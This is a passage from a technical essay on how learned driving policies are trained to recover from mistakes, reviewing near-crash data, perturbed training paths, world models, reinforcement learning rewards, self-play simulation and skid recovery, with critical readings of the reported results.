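Take the driver who looks up from a phone 7.5 metres behind a lorry, closing at 10 m/s. If the driver brakes at 8 m/s² and avoids the lorry, the record shows that braking at 8 m/s² works. It doesn't show that 6.7 m/s² would have been enough, or whether swerving would have been better. If another driver in exactly the same state brakes at 5 m/s² and hits the lorry at 5 m/s, the two records together show that the braking needed is between 5 and 8 m/s². But emergencies almost never start from identical states, so a developer usually has only one of the two records.

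Sarkar and colleagues studied 286 rear-end emergencies from SHRP 2, of which 278 were near-crashes and 8 were crashes. The driver only braked in 255 of them and also steered into another lane in the other 31. People who reviewed the videos judged that an escape path existed in 180 cases, so by their judgment at least 149 drivers could have steered away but only braked. The recordings can't show what would have happened if those drivers had steered. A policy that cloned these drivers would learn to brake without steering in most emergencies, whether or not that was the better choice.

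The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) reports that SHRP 2 drivers began braking with more time left before impact in near-crashes than in crashes. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) analysed 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, lorries and buses. How drivers braked depended strongly on urgency, measured by how quickly the vehicle ahead grew in the driver's view. A network trained only on routine approaches might learn that drivers always brake at about 1 m/s², but emergency records would give it examples of people braking harder when they have less room.

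### Emergencies that start with a distracted driver

A near-crash recording usually contains the mistake as well as the recovery. If the phone user looked down when the lorry was 27.5 metres away and looked up two seconds later, a recording with ten decisions a second has 20 examples of closing in without braking, followed by 12 or 13 of hard braking. Behaviour cloning on the whole clip would give the mistake more weight than the correction. The SHRP 2 annotations mark when the driver first reacted and when the evasive manoeuvre began, so a developer could discard everything before the recovery. Kelly and colleagues similarly trained only on what the human did after taking control.

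Distraction also affects the recovery. In Sarkar and colleagues' sample, 190 of the 286 drivers were doing something besides driving. In 126 cases, the driver was looking away when the time to collision fell to 10 seconds. Drivers were more likely to brake without steering if their last glance away from the road had lasted more than 1.3 seconds. If a policy's input includes only the road and not where the driver was looking, its training data would contain different responses to what appears to be the same situation.

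Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a driver would steer, and report that it was right for 95.86 per cent of the events held back from training. That figure is probably too high. They duplicated the rare steering events to balance the data, and set aside 30 per cent of the data for testing. Thirty per cent of the original events would be about 86, but a score of 95.86 per cent is possible only with at least 145. They therefore probably duplicated the events before splitting the data, which would have put copies of steering events the classifier had already seen into the test set. Always predicting "brake only" would be right for 89 per cent of the original events.

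A driving model can get too close to a lorry without being distracted by a phone, for example by braking slightly too gently or repeating its last command. If it ends up in the same state as the distracted driver, the same response is correct, because the state includes everything that affects what happens next. However, a model's mistakes may lead to some dangerous states much more often than human mistakes do, and to others much less often. The policy in the opening example settled 17.5 metres behind the lorry instead of 30. The SHRP 2 filters would not flag that, because nothing sudden happened. Takeover records are a better source for such errors, since the model was driving when they occurred.

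### Shifted cameras

Recorded emergencies are scarce and show only one response each, so researchers invented mistakes whose corrections they could calculate. Pomerleau did this in 1990 by shifting and rotating camera images. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA revived the idea for a much larger network that steered a car directly from camera images. They fitted extra cameras to the left and right of the central one, so each drive also recorded how the road would look from a car that had drifted to either side. They used software to generate rotated views and views from positions between the cameras.

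No human demonstrated how to steer from these positions, so the researchers adjusted the recorded steering to bring the car back to the right position and direction in two seconds. Defining the return by time matters because a correction that works at walking pace can be impossible at high speed. The curve with a 25-metre radius that returned Pomerleau's first van to its path required almost no grip at half a metre per second. At 20 m/s the same curve would require a sideways acceleration of $20^2/25=16$ m/s², twice the 8 m/s² used here as the limit for braking. The NVIDIA team tested the system in simulation and on roads but did not publish a comparison with the same network trained without shifted views, so their results don't show how much those views contributed.

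### ChauffeurNet and its perturbed paths

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) tested imitation on a relatively easy task with a large dataset. The network, developed at Waymo and Google, received a top-down drawing of the scene from a separate perception system and produced a path, which another program turned into steering and acceleration. The training data covered roughly 60 days of continuous driving (the paper gives both 26 million and about 30 million examples). With pure imitation, the car still sometimes got stuck behind parked vehicles on narrow streets or hit them.

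To teach recovery, they altered the recorded paths. They kept the start and end of a path fixed, moved the car's current position by up to half a metre along each axis and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the start, the altered position and the end, and trained the network to follow the second half, which led back to where the human had gone. They discarded curves that were too tight to drive and gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

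Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these paths because their training penalized any predicted position that overlapped another road user or lay off the road, and the penalties would rarely have applied without simulated collisions. But a network that imitated these paths would also copy the collisions, so the researchers switched off imitation for a randomly chosen half of the training examples and used only the other training terms.

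They tested the contribution of each change in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. In one test, the car approached a bend off-centre and pointing the wrong way:

| Training method | Recovered on the bend |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0% |
| With altered paths | 50% |
| With altered paths and penalties | 50% |
| With altered paths, penalties and less imitation | 100% |

At lower starting speeds, the altered paths alone were enough for the network to recover. At higher speeds, recovery also required giving the penalties more weight relative to imitation. Halving the weight of imitation worked as well here as switching it off for half the examples. But when the car had to pass a parked vehicle, the version with imitation switched off for half the examples collided in 10 per cent of cases, while all the other versions collided in about half.

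That version did worse in the third test, in which the car approached a slower one ahead. In the two cases where their speeds differed most, the car tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. The altered paths may have helped little here, since they could move the car at most half a metre closer to the vehicle ahead.

Bansal and colleagues found that pure imitation matched the human's path more closely than their full method on 10,000 ordinary examples, although it drove much worse. A developer who judged the methods only by distance from the human's path would have removed the changes that taught the car to recover. The full method also drove a real car, handling turns and stop signs, but the researchers acknowledged that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

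### Making the mistakes inside the network

Bansal and colleagues could move the car easily because their input was a drawing. They noted that this would be difficult with raw sensor data, since a moved car would need new camera images to match. Popov and colleagues objected that the developer has to choose the alterations by rule of thumb. They avoided both problems by changing the network's *latent state*, a list of 512 numbers that summarises what the cameras have seen.

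Their method uses a *world model*, a network that predicts the next latent state from earlier states and the car's action. During training, the policy sometimes continues from a state based on the recorded camera images and sometimes from one the world model predicted. The predictions depend on the policy's own actions and include some randomness, so they can contain situations that the human or expert driver never entered.

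The method trains the policy without a separate label for the correct recovery. It penalises the difference between the state that the world model predicts from the policy's actions and the state in the expert's recording at the same moment. Because the world model is a neural network, training can trace this difference back to the actions that caused it. The policy thus learns to choose actions that bring the predicted state closer to the recorded one.

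In one CARLA town, the policy completed 80 per cent of routes without a crash, compared with 30 per cent for behaviour cloning. The gap was smaller for average distance completed (0.9 kilometres against 0.8) and driving score (80 against 70). The cloned policy had the same structure when driving, but its training left out both the world model and the random sampling of states, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered more. Popov and colleagues also pushed the car onto the pavement or into oncoming traffic and saw it recover, but gave no success rate for these tests.

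Each training clip lasted 1.2 seconds, which is long enough for the policy to practise correcting a steering error but too short to show the gap to a lorry shrinking over several seconds. The world model was also trained on expert driving, so it would have to extrapolate if the policy moved far from what the expert did. A wrong prediction could then teach the policy a wrong recovery.

### Learning from failures without a correct answer

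Recent methods rely less on hand-made corrections. Some let the policy make its own mistakes in a simulator or a learned model of the world, often with reinforcement learning. Others keep the recording unchanged and evaluate alternative paths through the same scene, so a developer can use a bad example without knowing the best response.

Crashes and near-crashes could serve as labels for a risk estimator, a network that predicts how likely a state is to lead to a crash. The estimator would also need ordinary driving for comparison. Hankey and colleagues give the example of checking mirrors, which drivers do so often that it will precede many crashes. An analyst who looked only at crashes might conclude that mirror checks were dangerous, so the team also coded 32,586 samples of ordinary driving.

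Such an estimator would learn how dangerous a state was for the drivers in the recordings. If most distracted drivers who were 7.5 metres behind a lorry went on to crash, it would rate that state as almost hopeless, even though immediate braking would prevent the crash. It could help a policy avoid such states, but would be less useful for recovering from them.

A bad example can also show a policy what to avoid, but it doesn't show which alternative is better. A policy that learns only that braking at 5 m/s² failed has no reason to prefer 7 m/s² to 3 m/s². Comparisons between two paths give more guidance. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the negative-aware planning method NegWAM, describe an earlier system, DriveDPO, that learns to prefer safer paths over unsafe ones that resemble human driving.

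### Negative-aware planning

NegWAM starts from a model that predicts future camera images and the car's path together. Zhang and colleagues first trained this model to imitate human driving on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, then continued training it with bad examples. These were the zero-scoring paths that their library search had found close to the human's path, and each training step used up to 16 of them. The model could not supply bad examples itself, because eight paths it generated for the same scene differed by an average of only 2 centimetres.

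The first new training term pushes the predicted path away from each bad one. If $a$ is the average distance between the bad path and the human's, and $d$ is the distance between the bad path and the prediction, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\ 0.9\,a-d)$$

Suppose a bad path runs 0.8 metres to the left of the human's. A prediction 0.3 metres to the left is 0.5 metres from the bad path, so the penalty is $0.72-0.5=0.22$. A prediction that matches the human's path has no penalty because it is 0.8 metres from the bad path, but the same is true of a prediction 1.6 metres to the left, on the far side of the bad path. The original imitation term still applies and keeps the model near the human's path.

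The second term trains the model to score the human's path above the bad ones for the scene in front of the car. Zhang and colleagues remove the scoring part after training, so it adds almost no running time. But the model was already slow, taking 0.88 seconds for each plan, and a car at 25 m/s travels 22 metres in that time.

On a difficult NAVSIM test set, the model scored 37.7 out of 100 before this training. Training it for longer without bad examples raised the score to 38.2. Adding only the repulsion term raised it to 39.1, adding only the comparison term raised it to 38.8, and adding both raised it to 40.4. The strongest comparable method, Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of the earlier system BeyondDrive, scored 38.8. A rule-based planner that takes no camera input scored 56.6.

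The improvement is less certain than these figures suggest. NAVSIM has no separate data for tuning, so Zhang and colleagues compared seven settings on the same difficult test set and reported the best score, 40.4. The other six settings scored between 39.0 and 39.8, which would reduce the lead over BeyondDrive from 1.6 points to between 0.2 and 1.0. Training also used the same kind of score to identify bad paths, so the model was learning to avoid what the test penalises.

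The gain came mostly from keeping the car on the road. In the original test scenes, the score for staying within the drivable area rose from 88.7 to 94.4, while the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 96.8 to 96.6.

NAVSIM judges a single four-second plan, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the model in closed loop in a simulator called HUGSIM, without retraining it. They compared it with DriveWAM, which uses the same approach without bad examples. The scores below combine progress, safety and comfort:

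| Scenarios | DriveWAM | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Overall | 27.2 | 30.6 |

NegWAM improved the overall score only because it did much better in easy scenarios. In the other scenarios, where recovery would presumably matter more, it did slightly worse. These results give little reason to think that learning to avoid bad paths also taught the model to recover.

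### DriveSafer and catastrophic failures

An average score can also hide how often a planner fails badly. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) therefore focuses on catastrophic failures, its term for plans that score zero on NAVSIM. According to the paper, a plan scores zero if the car hits a moving object such as a vehicle or pedestrian, leaves the permitted driving area, or departs significantly from the intended direction. Going straight on after an instruction to turn right would count, even if nobody was in danger.

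They started with DiffusionDrive, a planner that uses cameras and lidar and refines a few typical paths to fit the scene. They added training penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and changing speed or direction too abruptly. DiffusionDrive detects where other road users are but doesn't predict where they will go, so they added a small network layer to predict their movements.

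DriveSafer also runs a check while the car is driving. It takes DiffusionDrive's preferred path and creates variants by changing the speed or direction by 5 per cent or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores all of these against a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and picks the safest.

DiffusionDrive failed catastrophically in 653 of 12,146 test scenes (5.4 per cent) and DriveSafer in 340 (2.8 per cent), a reduction of 48 per cent. Most of the reduction came from failures to stay on the road, which fell from 448 to 154. Other catastrophic failures fell by only 9 per cent, from 205 to 186. The general score for avoiding collisions barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3.

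This pattern makes sense, because DriveSafer can compare a path directly with the map, while avoiding a collision requires predicting what other road users will do. The map check also relies on an accurate estimate of where the car is within its lane. Sural and Rajkumar don't separate the effect of the training penalties from that of the check while driving. If most of the improvement came from the check, the underlying network may have learned little about safe driving. Each test scene starts where a human driver had put the car, so even a large reduction in failures wouldn't show that the planner can recover from its own mistakes.

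### Errors that nobody generated

Most of the errors these methods use are small, and many are sideways. Pomerleau moved the van by up to 1.25 metres, and ChauffeurNet's alterations moved the car by up to half a metre along each axis. NegWAM's bad paths stay within a metre of the human's on average. But a driver who is 7.5 metres behind a lorry and should be 30 metres behind it is out of position by 22.5 metres. Designers could generate examples of that too, by shortening the gap in a recording and calculating the braking required, but they would first have to realise that the policy might need them. Popov and colleagues let a world model produce the errors, which leaves more to chance, though the designers still choose how much randomness to add and how long an error can develop.

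A wider range of errors would make it harder to supply the correct response to each one. ChauffeurNet's curves lead back to the human's path even when another car is in the way, and its additional penalties only partly make up for this. Popov and colleagues trained their model in CARLA on recordings of an expert program, which had been trained by reinforcement learning. The expert scored 88.4 out of 100 on the simulator's driving test, so its recordings could pass on its faults to the model.

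In NegWAM, the scoring rule determines which paths the model learns to avoid. A path that collides with another vehicle can score zero and become an example of what to avoid, but one that passes 10 centimetres from a cyclist only loses some points for being too close. Unless that path breaks another rule, the search doesn't select it as an example, and the model never learns to avoid it.

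## Can a driving model learn recovery by practising in simulation?

NegWAM learned to avoid only the errors that its scoring rule had marked as failures. A policy that practises in a simulator finds errors by making them. If it brakes too gently behind a lorry, the simulator calculates the shorter gap, and the policy has to continue from there until it recovers or crashes. It can therefore experience chains of mistakes that no designer would have thought to generate and that more recordings of careful driving would not contain. But practice helps only if the simulator correctly predicts what happens in dangerous states, which are the states with the least real driving data to check it against.

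### How rewards teach, and what they leave out

In reinforcement learning, a formula rewards or penalises each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody has to supply the right action. A policy that starts 7.5 metres behind a lorry, closing at 10 m/s, can try braking at 5 m/s² and receive a penalty for the collision, then try 7 m/s² and receive none. Real emergencies almost never allow this comparison, but a simulator can restart the same one as often as necessary.

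Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added together two simple rewards:

$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d-1,\ 0),\qquad R_{\text{road}}=\text{clip}(-1-e,\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, $e$ is the distance to the road edge (negative while the car is on the road), and "clip" keeps the result between $-2$ and 0. A car that passes 10 centimetres from another vehicle loses 0.9 points at that step. With the $\gamma$ of 0.92 used in the paper and 15 steps a second, the rate of its recordings, a penalty two seconds ahead would count for only 8 per cent of an immediate one, so the incentive to act early is weak.

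Neither reward depends on how far the car travels, so a car parked in an empty road gets a perfect score. When Lu and colleagues trained a policy on these rewards alone, it swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71 to 78 per cent of the distance the human driver had. At one junction it slowed down for no good reason, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In a version that also imitated human driving, adding a small reward for progress got the car much further with little loss of safety, but a large one made it less safe.

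A longer list of rewards can create new loopholes. *DeFIX* (Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula that gives one point per step for each metre per second of speed on a clear road. When the car should brake for a red light or another road user, the formula gives 50 points per step for braking, minus the car's speed. It subtracts 1,500 points for a collision and 100 for standing still for a minute. With these terms alone, a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle would receive 50 points a step for keeping its brakes on, more than it could get by overtaking at any realistic speed. For one labelled type of situation, the formula drops the braking terms and rewards only speed, which removes the incentive to stay stopped there. The designers had to anticipate that situation, much as ChauffeurNet's designers had to choose which errors to generate.

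### Practice close to an accident

In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) argued that near-accidents are hard for a single network because a small change in the state can require a completely different action. A car turning left across traffic should go if the oncoming car is slow enough, and wait if it is slightly faster. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so one trained on both cases may creep into the junction, which could be worse than going or waiting.

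They therefore trained one policy to imitate timid driving and another to imitate aggressive driving. They then used reinforcement learning to train a third network to choose between the two, with a penalty for every step taken and a very large one for a collision. They tested the combined system in five situations, such as a car ahead that stops abruptly, an oncoming car that cuts into the lane and a merge against a driver who speeds up to close the gap. The system collided less often than a policy that imitated a mixture of both styles, and about as often as the timid policy, but finished faster than either. At any moment, though, it could do only what one of its two policies would do, so practice taught it when to be careful but not how to brake harder or swerve more sharply than those policies already could.

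Dagdanov and colleagues instead trained a policy on a known failure. They let an imitation policy drive every route in one CARLA town, picked a place where it had failed to get past a stationary vehicle, and trained a new policy from starting points 3 to 10 metres away. Another network learned when to switch from the imitation policy to the new one. The combination completed 15 per cent more of its routes than the closest competing method, though its overall driving score was only 3 per cent higher. They trained and tested in the same town, so the result doesn't show whether the new skill carries over to other roads.

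### Imitation with and without a reward

Lu and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, with over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco cut into ten-second scenes. Their combined method maximises the expected reward plus a term for imitating the recorded driver:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of recordings and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. In states that the recordings cover, both terms guide the policy. Elsewhere it depends mainly on the reward.

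The researchers trained a network to predict whether an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash in each scene, and used its predictions to rank the scenes by difficulty. They then trained all four policies on the hardest tenth. Closed-loop imitation also practises in the simulator, but it is trained only to resemble human driving. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the car hit something or left the road.

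| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Progress compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the hardest 1 per cent of scenes, adding the reward reduced failures by 38 per cent compared with closed-loop imitation and by 55 per cent compared with cloning. The advantage shrank as the scenes became easier. Over all scenes, which came from a separate collection, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method, although the difference was about as large as the variation between repeated training runs. The combined method also drove shorter distances, and some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly.

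The choice of training scenes mattered about as much as the reward. On the hardest 1 per cent of scenes, closed-loop imitation failed 4.21 per cent of the time when trained on the hardest tenth and 7.28 per cent when trained on all scenes. Practice on difficult scenes therefore helped even without a reward for safety.

The other road users in this simulator followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined method by cause. In 15 of them, another road user hit the car because it was no longer where the human driver had been. A real driver might have braked, so the table probably overstates some failures. With replayed traffic, the policy also gets no practice with people who react to it. Later work has replaced much of this traffic with vehicles that respond.

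### Practising against copies of itself

In *self-play*, a single policy network controls every vehicle in a scene, each from its own point of view, and the computer runs hundreds or thousands of scenes at once, as *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. Training updates this shared network after each batch of driving. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), up to 64 vehicles share a scene. The vehicles act at random at first and crash often. As the policy improves, the other vehicles also drive better, and the situations become harder without anyone having to design them.

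Self-play therefore exposes a policy to other drivers' mistakes as well as its own. For example, a van can pull in 10 metres ahead because the copy of the policy driving it misjudged the gap, a situation that noise injection could not have produced.

*TerraZero* (2026) credits Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) with the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving. Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a vehicle crashed or left the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco.

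These figures are not directly comparable, because Gigaflow's vehicles drove among copies of themselves. If the copies all learn the same way of deciding who goes first through a narrow gap, they get no practice with a human who expects the opposite. Some researchers add an imitation term to keep self-play close to human driving, but *TerraZero* argues that this also limits the policy to the range of behaviour in the recordings. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to work towards Gigaflow's result with PufferDrive, an open simulator. The attempt fell short of Gigaflow's performance, but it made major changes to the training, so it doesn't show that the original figure was wrong.

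A Gigaflow policy also can't drive from cameras. *Pictura* (2026) points out that it receives exact descriptions of the road and nearby vehicles, which very few on-board sensors, if any, could supply.

### From simplified states to real cameras

Rowe and colleagues built Gigapixel to avoid this problem. Training a large camera-based network by trial and error would take too long, so they start with a small *teacher* network that receives exact positions and lanes as input, as Gigaflow's policy does. The teacher trains by self-play for 25 billion steps, summed across all vehicles. Its reward includes terms for collisions, leaving the road and comfort. The weights on the terms vary randomly between vehicles, so some drive cautiously and others aggressively.

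The *student* is a planner that takes simple images as input. Vehicles and pedestrians are drawn as boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres, so one graphics processor can run 50,000 vehicle steps a second. Because the student controls every vehicle, its own errors and those of its copies lead it into difficult situations. From each state it reaches, the simulator starts a parallel copy of the scene in which the teacher takes over, and the student learns to output the path that the teacher drove. This is DAgger with a program as the expert. In a comparison using a smaller network, this method reached the same driving score as reinforcement learning from images in about 3,000 times fewer steps.

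To adapt the model to real cameras, Rowe and colleagues paired photographs with Gigapixel drawings of the same moments. They froze the part of the network that plans and trained only the part that interprets images, until a photograph produced nearly the same internal signals and the same path as the matching drawing. The planner therefore keeps what it learned by practising in simulation. They also tested a simpler, single-path version of the planner on HUGSIM, the closed-loop simulator used to test NegWAM. Its score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 when they left out the matching of internal signals.

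The table compares the full planner with the same design trained on human paths, with and without added recovery examples from simulation.

| HUGSIM level | Human paths | Human paths and simulated recoveries | Gigapixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 25.8 | 21.6 |
| Average | 35.7 | 38.1 | 38.5 |

Gigapixel averaged 2.8 points more than the planner trained only on human paths, and nearly all of the gain came from the medium level. Rowe and colleagues say the human-trained planner did better only at the extreme level, but in their results it also did better at the easy level. A planner trained on human paths plus simulated recoveries had almost the same average as Gigapixel, so self-play isn't the only way to get this improvement.

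In the extreme scenes, other vehicles try to cause a collision. In the examples Rowe and colleagues looked at, the human-trained planner tended to drive fast, which happened to carry it away from its attackers, while the Gigapixel planner gave way and often got stuck. They also report that the human-trained planner hit things at 5.27 m/s on average, compared with 1.95 m/s for the Gigapixel planner. A collision at the higher speed has about seven times the energy. However, these averages cover all four levels, so they don't establish why the scores differ on the extreme level. A policy that always yields hasn't learned to drive away from an attacker, which is sometimes the right response.

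In the clearest example of recovery, the car starts near the edge of the road and needs a slow, careful turn to stay on it. The Gigapixel planner slows down and steers back into its lane, while the planner trained on human paths turns too little and drifts off the road. Rowe and colleagues illustrate this case without giving a success rate, but their results on NAVSIM-v2, which also tests plans from displaced positions, are consistent with this example. From those positions, the Gigapixel planner scored 63.5 and the human-trained planner scored 59.4, although the Gigapixel planner did slightly worse from the positions in the original recordings.

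The single-path version scored 18.6 on HUGSIM after behaviour cloning in Gigapixel, 30.1 after practising as the only learner in each scene, and 33.2 after self-play, in which it controlled all the vehicles. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning in states the policy had reached itself.

This kind of practice helps much less with unfamiliar scenes. Gigapixel can't draw debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting, so a burning vehicle would look like any other box. The teacher can also react to a pedestrian who is hidden from the student's view, and no amount of training would let the student copy that reaction.

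### Recovering from a skid

The off-course states discussed so far involve a car that is in the wrong place or at the wrong speed but still responds normally to its controls. On ice, or after a violent swerve, a car may not respond normally. A tyre produces sideways force by rolling at a slight angle to its direction of travel. As the angle grows, the force rises to a peak and then falls, so steering more sharply during a skid can give less control. Braking and cornering also share the tyre's limited grip. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, but it is not designed to recover a car that is already sliding.

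Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, trained a policy for that purpose. They count a car as recovered when it meets all their conditions at once. Its skid angle, the angle between where it points and where it is moving, must be within about 4 degrees. It must also point within 5 degrees of the lane's direction, rotate at no more than 10 degrees per second, steer by no more than 10 degrees and be within 1.1 metres of the lane's centre. The attempt fails if the car is ever further from the centre than that. They also limit how quickly the skid angle and the rotation may be changing, to exclude cars that are only passing through a stable state. Those limits are loose, because a car can meet them even when its skid angle is changing fast enough to cross the whole permitted range in 0.02 seconds.

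They first trained the policy to race, with a reward for progress and a penalty for leaving the track. It learned to drift, deliberately sliding the car through corners, because that was the fastest way round. They then continued training it on recovery, with 100 points for recovering, a penalty of 50 for leaving the lane and a deduction of one point per second, so success mattered far more than speed.

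The simulated tests started from 294 combinations of skid angle, rotation, speed and heading, many of them far more extreme than anything in the recovery training:

| Controller | Recovered, out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Stanley path tracker | 38 |
| Model predictive controller | 43 |
| Trained on recovery only | 94 |
| Recovery only, wider range of starting states | 87 |
| Recovery only, range widened in stages | 92 |
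| Trained on racing only | 95 |
| Trained on racing, then recovery | 109 |

The two conventional controllers are fairly weak baselines. The Stanley path tracker steers towards a line at a constant speed, so it can't brake. The model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, uses a simpler tyre model than the simulator. Ilie and colleagues don't claim to beat the best controllers designed for drifting.

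Among the learned policies, training from a wider range of skids didn't improve recovery, but learning to race did, even though racing never included the recovery task. Stanley recovered almost only when the car's rotation was already reducing the skid. The racing policy also recovered in many cases where the rotation was making the skid worse, probably because it had practised getting out of drifts. A policy may therefore learn more from a task that requires sustained control in dangerous states than from starting in a variety of them.

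Even the best policy failed from 185 of the 294 states. Nobody knows how many of those were recoverable, because Ilie and colleagues widened the range of states until every controller failed in the most extreme corners. The 37 per cent success rate depends on the range they chose, just as the shares in the braking example depended on the range of gaps.

They then tested the method on a real one-tenth-scale car with plastic tyre covers on a smooth floor. To match the simulator to the car, they recorded it under manual control, replayed the same commands in simulation and adjusted 29 values, most of them describing the tyres, until the simulated car moved like the real one. During training they also varied the most influential tyre values and the response of the controls, usually by about 5 per cent and never by more than 15. The new policy recovered in all 30 runs from an easy skid, 28 of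 29 from a medium one and 15 of 30 from a hard one. Stanley recovered in 21, 4 and none of the 30 runs at each level. The trials used a straight path without traffic, speeds of roughly 3 to 4 m/s, and external cameras to measure the car's position and movement. The car stopped as soon as it had recovered, so the trials didn't test whether an ordinary controller could have taken over.

### Simulators that generate the world

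Gigapixel's boxes and a model of four tyres leave out most of what a car meets on the road. A generative world model can simulate more of it, because it learns from video how to generate the next images given the current scene and the car's actions. Waymo (2026) introduced one built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It produces matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can alter a scene by describing the change in words, rearranging the road users or giving the car a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a vehicle driving the wrong way. The model can also replay a real event and simulate what might have happened if the car had acted differently.

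A realistic simulation can still show the wrong outcome. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam footage from just before real crashes. The models often generated a future without a collision. Their training data consisted almost entirely of journeys that had ended safely. A policy practising in such a model could fail to brake behind a lorry, receive no penalty because the model shows no collision, and so learn that failing to brake is safe.

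The Wisconsin researchers trained a new model on 6,194 crash clips and routine driving, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. They report that it predicts imminent collisions more faithfully while keeping false ones fairly rare. They used it to choose between paths rather than to train a policy. In 200 difficult scenes where only one of two planners had succeeded, it picked the better path more reliably than Vista did. But each crash video shows the result of only one action.

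*ReSim* (2025) addresses that gap by adding risky driving from a conventional simulator, where dangerous actions hurt no one, to the world model's training data. The model learns the consequences of poor driving this way, but those consequences are based on the simulator's assumptions about vehicles and people.

### Grip, reactions and sensor faults

Tyre grip strongly affects whether a recovery that works in simulation would work on the road. Suppose a simulator sets the maximum braking rate at 8 m/s² and varies it by up to 15 per cent, as Ilie and colleagues varied their tyre values. The policy would then practise with rates as low as 6.8 m/s², at which a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 29 metres to stop. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres. Engineers can model grip well without crash data by measuring braking on an empty track and correcting the simulator.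 They still have to include enough surfaces, and the car has to recognise which one it is on.

Generated video doesn't solve this problem by itself. The Wisconsin model takes the car's future path as an input, so it can show the car following a path that its tyres couldn't hold. A separate vehicle model has to rule out such paths. Waymo says its simulator responds to specific driving inputs, but its announcement includes no measurements of how closely a simulated skid or emergency stop matches a real one.

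Human reactions are harder to check, because researchers can't ethically provoke real emergencies in traffic. If a policy practises pulling out in front of a car that is approaching 10 m/s faster, and the simulated driver behind reacts one second sooner than a real driver would, the policy can learn to accept gaps that are 10 metres too short. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) identifies a related weakness in learned traffic models, which work best when they control every vehicle in the scene. During training, the policy controls one of those vehicles. Retraining the traffic model with some vehicles outside its control makes the traffic more realistic, but there are few recordings of how people respond to the strange manoeuvres that an unfinished policy makes.

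Near-crash records could provide a partial check. A developer could start the simulator from the state just before a recorded emergency and see whether the simulated drivers brake as late and as hard as the real ones did. But such records are scarce, and they show how people reacted to other people's mistakes, not to a driving model's.

A sensor fault that delays detection by a fraction of a second can turn a successful simulated recovery into a crash. The driver 7.5 metres behind the lorry had 1.25 metres to spare under full braking. If a dirty lens delayed detection of the lorry by 0.2 seconds, the car would travel another 2 metres before braking and hit it. Waymo's model can generate camera and lidar data for fog, snow and darkness, but Waymo reports no tests of blocked, misaligned or failing sensors. Simulated faults should be easier to check than simulated human reactions, since engineers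 can cover a camera or disconnect a sensor on a test track and compare the result with the simulated data.

Staged tests can also cover some dangerous encounters. The Wisconsin researchers pushed a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a research van and used the recordings to test their model, which had never trained on data from that van. They report that its ability to choose between paths carried over to the new images. The van moved slowly and the dummy couldn't react, so the test is evidence about how the model interprets the images, but not about tyre grip at its limit or how a frightened pedestrian would behave.

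Where no such check is possible, a developer can train over a wide range of assumptions, for example with drivers who take anywhere from half a second to three seconds to react. This protects the policy only if the real value lies within the range. A policy that must be safe with the slowest driver in the range will also leave longer gaps and wait more often than most traffic requires.

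## What can protect a learned driver in states it has not mastered?

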